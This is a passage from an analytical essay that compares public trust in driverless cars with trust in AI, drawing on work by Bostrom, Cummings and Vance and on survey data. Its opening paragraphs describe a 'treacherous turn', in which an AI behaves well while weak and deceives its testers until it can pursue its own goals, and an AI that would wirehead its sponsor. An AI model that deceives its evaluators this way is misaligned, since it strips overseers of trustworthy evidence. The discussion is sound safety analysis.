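The second step assumes that all the danger comes from bad judgement. Greater intelligence would help the lorry, which misread the road. But if an AI has goals that conflict with people's, greater intelligence makes it better at pursuing them. Bostrom calls the result a "treacherous turn", in which the AI cooperates while weak and acts on its own goals once it is strong enough.

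A sandbox test can't detect such an AI, just as a driving examiner can't detect a learner who plans to speed after getting a licence. If a safe AI and a strategic one would both pass every test, then

P(safe | passed) = P(safe).

Someone who thought the AI had a 50% chance of being safe should still think so after a thousand tests, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't change that. A driver also learns almost nothing from a thousand miles without a fatal crash, but more miles would help, because the upper bound on the car's failure rate (3/n after n miles without a failure) keeps falling.

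Bostrom also describes a version in which the AI's early good behaviour is not a pretence but is still a poor guide to what it does later. An AI built to make its sponsor happy gives useful answers and earns money, until it works out that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would make the sponsor happier.

The first half of Bostrom's story has partly come true. Waymo's taxis have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and newer emergency braking prevents more crashes than older versions did. Yet most of the public hasn't drawn the lesson. In YouGov's May 2026 poll, more Americans expected driverless cars to increase deaths and injuries than to reduce them. The poll is only weak evidence against Bostrom, because in his story researchers backed by a large industry decide to release the AI, and both groups know the crash figures much better than the public does.

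Some critics reply that today's language models are already fairly general and do roughly what people want, without waiting for a chance to act differently. An AI that was waiting for such a chance would also behave well in the meantime, so good behaviour can't prove the critics right. But if good behaviour were no evidence at all, people could not come to trust a capable AI by watching it. They would need other evidence, such as an understanding of how it reaches its decisions.

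### Cummings on unfamiliar situations

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former safety adviser to NHTSA, has a much lower opinion of the cars' intelligence. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, she argues that self-driving cars and language models work on the same principles. Both rely on patterns in their training data, which a language model uses to guess the next word and a car uses to guess the next steering input. Neither understands the situation, so both struggle when the world doesn't match the data.

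One of her examples is a Cruise taxi that hit the back of an articulated bus in March 2023. The software had used the dimensions of an ordinary bus to estimate where this one ended. It rejected the correct measurement from the car's lidar, a laser sensor.

Waymo's troubles on freeways fit her argument. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California restricted the company's freeway driving after its taxis entered construction zones in May 2026, and that Waymo made corrections and gradually brought the rides back from late July. More taxis entered construction zones before November, when the state banned Waymo from freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into such zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Roadworks are common, but their layout varies, which makes them hard to learn from examples.

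Her argument doesn't show that the cars are dangerous overall, though. Suppose that 1% of miles involve unfamiliar situations, that a driverless car crashes ten times as often as a human in those miles, and that it crashes 90% less often in the rest. If human drivers crash equally often in both, the car's crash rate relative to theirs is

0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 0.1 ≈ 0.20.

The car would have 80% fewer crashes even though it handled new situations terribly. The numbers are invented, but they show how Cummings's claim about the weakness and Waymo's average could both be right.

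Later evidence fits two of her more specific claims less well. She wrote that self-driving cars had about twice as many rear-end collisions as human drivers. Waymo now reports 48% fewer rear-end crashes with injuries than its human benchmark, although her figure wasn't limited to Waymo or to injuries. She also warned that blocked streets had turned San Franciscans against the cars and that such feelings might lead the public to reject them. By July 2025, 67% of the city's voters supported them, though Cruise was no longer operating there.

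"Same principles" is also a loose description. Waymo has experimented with EMMA, a model that uses language-model technology for driving. According to Fortune (2025), EMMA helped detect objects, but it wasn't ready to drive by itself because it could process only a few image frames and didn't use lidar or radar. Language models have improved a lot since Cummings wrote, so the failures of a self-driving taxi in 2023 are weak evidence of what language models can't do in late 2026.

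Waymo uses simulation to prepare its software for unfamiliar situations. Axios' *Future of Mobility* describes the company's World Model, which can generate tornadoes and wandering elephants. It also reports Cummings' reply that only testing can show whether such models are good enough, and that there isn't enough testing.

### Vance on worst cases

In 2022, AI had advanced fast with language while self-driving cars seemed stuck. *Humans are very reliable agents* (Vance, 2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested this was because researchers score most AI on its average performance, whereas a car has to match people at their most reliable. About one person dies per 100 million miles driven in the United States. If drivers make 100 decisions a mile, about one decision in 10 billion is fatal.

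The first three rows of the table use Vance's figures. The last two apply the same rate of 100 decisions per mile to Waymo's data on crashes with a serious injury or death.

| Task | One failure in about |
|---|---|
| Best models reading handwritten digits | 1,000 |
| Text generator that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, trained for reliability | 33,000 |
| American drivers avoiding a death | 10 billion decisions |
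| Human drivers avoiding a serious injury, by Waymo's benchmark | 470 million decisions |
| Waymo's taxis avoiding a serious injury | 9 billion decisions |

An ordinary benchmark is too small to measure this kind of reliability. The digit test has 10,000 images, so by the 3/n rule a perfect score would show only that the error rate was probably below 3 in 10,000.

Vance's comparison makes people look more reliable than they are, because most bad driving decisions don't kill anyone, while a misread digit counts as a failure at once. A driver who drifts out of the lane can usually steer back, and engineers have spent a century improving roads and cars so that mistakes are less likely to kill. This is a better objection than the one readers of the post raised, that a driver doesn't make 100 life-or-death decisions a mile. With only one a mile, drivers would still be about 3,000 times as reliable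 as Redwood's model.

The comparison between Waymo and human drivers largely avoids this problem, since both use the same streets. By that measure, driverless cars have met the reliability standard that Vance thought was holding them back, at least for serious injuries on city streets. They now provide more than half a million rides a week, according to Sataua. Reaching this point took well over a decade of work on a single task, which supports Vance's view that each further gain in reliability takes a lot of work.

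Vance's closing warning is more convincing. This sort of engineering might produce AI systems that "appear safe, and almost always are safe" but fail catastrophically in conditions nobody anticipated. Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, while one software fault can affect a whole fleet. More than 1,500 Waymo taxis stalled in San Francisco's blackout. If each had injured someone instead, the injuries from that one evening would have outnumbered the 841 injury crashes that Waymo says its cars have avoided. Nobody could have foreseen this from the fleet's average safety record up to the day before.

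### Do people who trust AI trust AI driving?

Rafe and Das measured how closely the two attitudes are related. They used an August 2024 Pew survey in which 5,410 American adults judged whether AI would do better or worse than a person at various jobs, including driving someone from one place to another. They scored each person's general attitude to AI from seven other questions, such as whether the person felt more excited or concerned about it.

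People whose general attitude to AI was one standard deviation more favourable rated AI driving 0.29 standard deviations higher, with other characteristics held constant. This was the strongest link in the analysis, about nine times as strong as the link with worry about bad driving in the person's own community. But all the factors in the model together explained only 12.4% of the variation in ratings of AI driving, so many people must like AI but distrust its driving, or the reverse.

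A single survey can't show which attitude influences the other. Few Americans had ridden in a driverless car by 2024, so most people had probably formed a view of AI first and applied it to cars. People's general attitude toward AI also predicted how they rated it in the other jobs Rafe and Das examined, including medical diagnosis, hiring and loan decisions, so driving isn't a special case.

Even if all the influence ran from cars to AI, it would be modest. A first ride in Guangzhou raised trust in driverless taxis by roughly 0.7 standard deviations. Multiplying that by 0.29 gives an improvement of about 0.2 standard deviations in attitude to AI, and only among people who took a ride.

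### AI that assists and AI that decides

Attitudes to AI in medicine are a closer parallel to the preference for Level 2 over driverless cars. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a June 2026 Pew survey of 3,488 adults. In it, 78% were open to AI translating for a patient, but 52% wanted a human to do a final review and 26% would let the AI work alone. Only 5% would let AI decide insurance claims alone, and 46% wanted it to have no part in those decisions.

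Many people therefore object to AI in insurance decisions even with human review. Some may simply distrust insurers and expect them to use AI to refuse claims. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, likewise finds that trust in AI depends partly on trust in the institution using it. People tend to support AI that adds to human abilities and to be more sceptical of AI that replaces human judgement or threatens their rights. Only ten of the studies were specifically about self-driving cars.

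Overall opinion about medical AI has also changed little, although AI improved enormously between 2022 and 2026. In 2026, 37% of Americans thought AI would improve patients' health and 36% thought it would make it worse, much the same as in 2022. But among adults under 30, the share expecting worse health rose from 29% to 45%, while people over 65 became more optimistic.

Drivers' experience is a reason to doubt how well human review will work. The Volvo and Tesla drivers were supposed to supervise a system that was nearly always right, and many gradually paid less attention. A doctor who has approved 500 correct AI diagnoses may check the next one less carefully. Hospitals could test this by slipping known errors into the AI's output and counting how many the reviewers catch in the first week and the tenth. If the doctors behave like the drivers, the review will protect patients less than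 they expect.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A car's errors are unusually easy to see and count. When a self-driving taxi drives into roadworks, other people can film it, and Waymo must report even minor crashes to the regulator. By contrast, a chatbot can give a wrong answer that its user never notices. Even the record for cars has to be interpreted carefully because, as Bryan Reimer of MIT's AgeLab told Sataua, the software keeps changing and older versions drove many of the miles.

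Driving is also a narrow task. The car has to steer, accelerate and brake within a set area, and when it can't handle a situation, it can often stop and request help from remote staff. Success at this is weak evidence that another AI can judge a parole case. There is no comparable limit on what people may ask a general AI system to do, and for many of those tasks doing nothing isn't a safe choice.

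The third difference is that researchers know roughly how often human drivers crash, though Waymo and IIHS disagree widely about the rate in San Francisco. For most other work, estimates of the human error rate are close to guesswork. Vance tried to estimate how often a McDonald's worker racially abuses a customer, starting from 70 million customers a day and about one news story a year. Nobody knows what share of incidents makes the news. If it is one in ten, the rate is about one in 2.5 billion customers, and if it is one in a hundred, the rate is about one in 250 million.

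These differences could make people trust other AI systems more readily than cars. In the forecasting experiments, people lost confidence in a statistical model after they saw its errors. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject gets a fluent answer and often can't tell whether it is wrong, so they may keep trusting the chatbot despite its errors. Their overtrust could last much longer than that of a driver who has just seen their car drift across a lane line.
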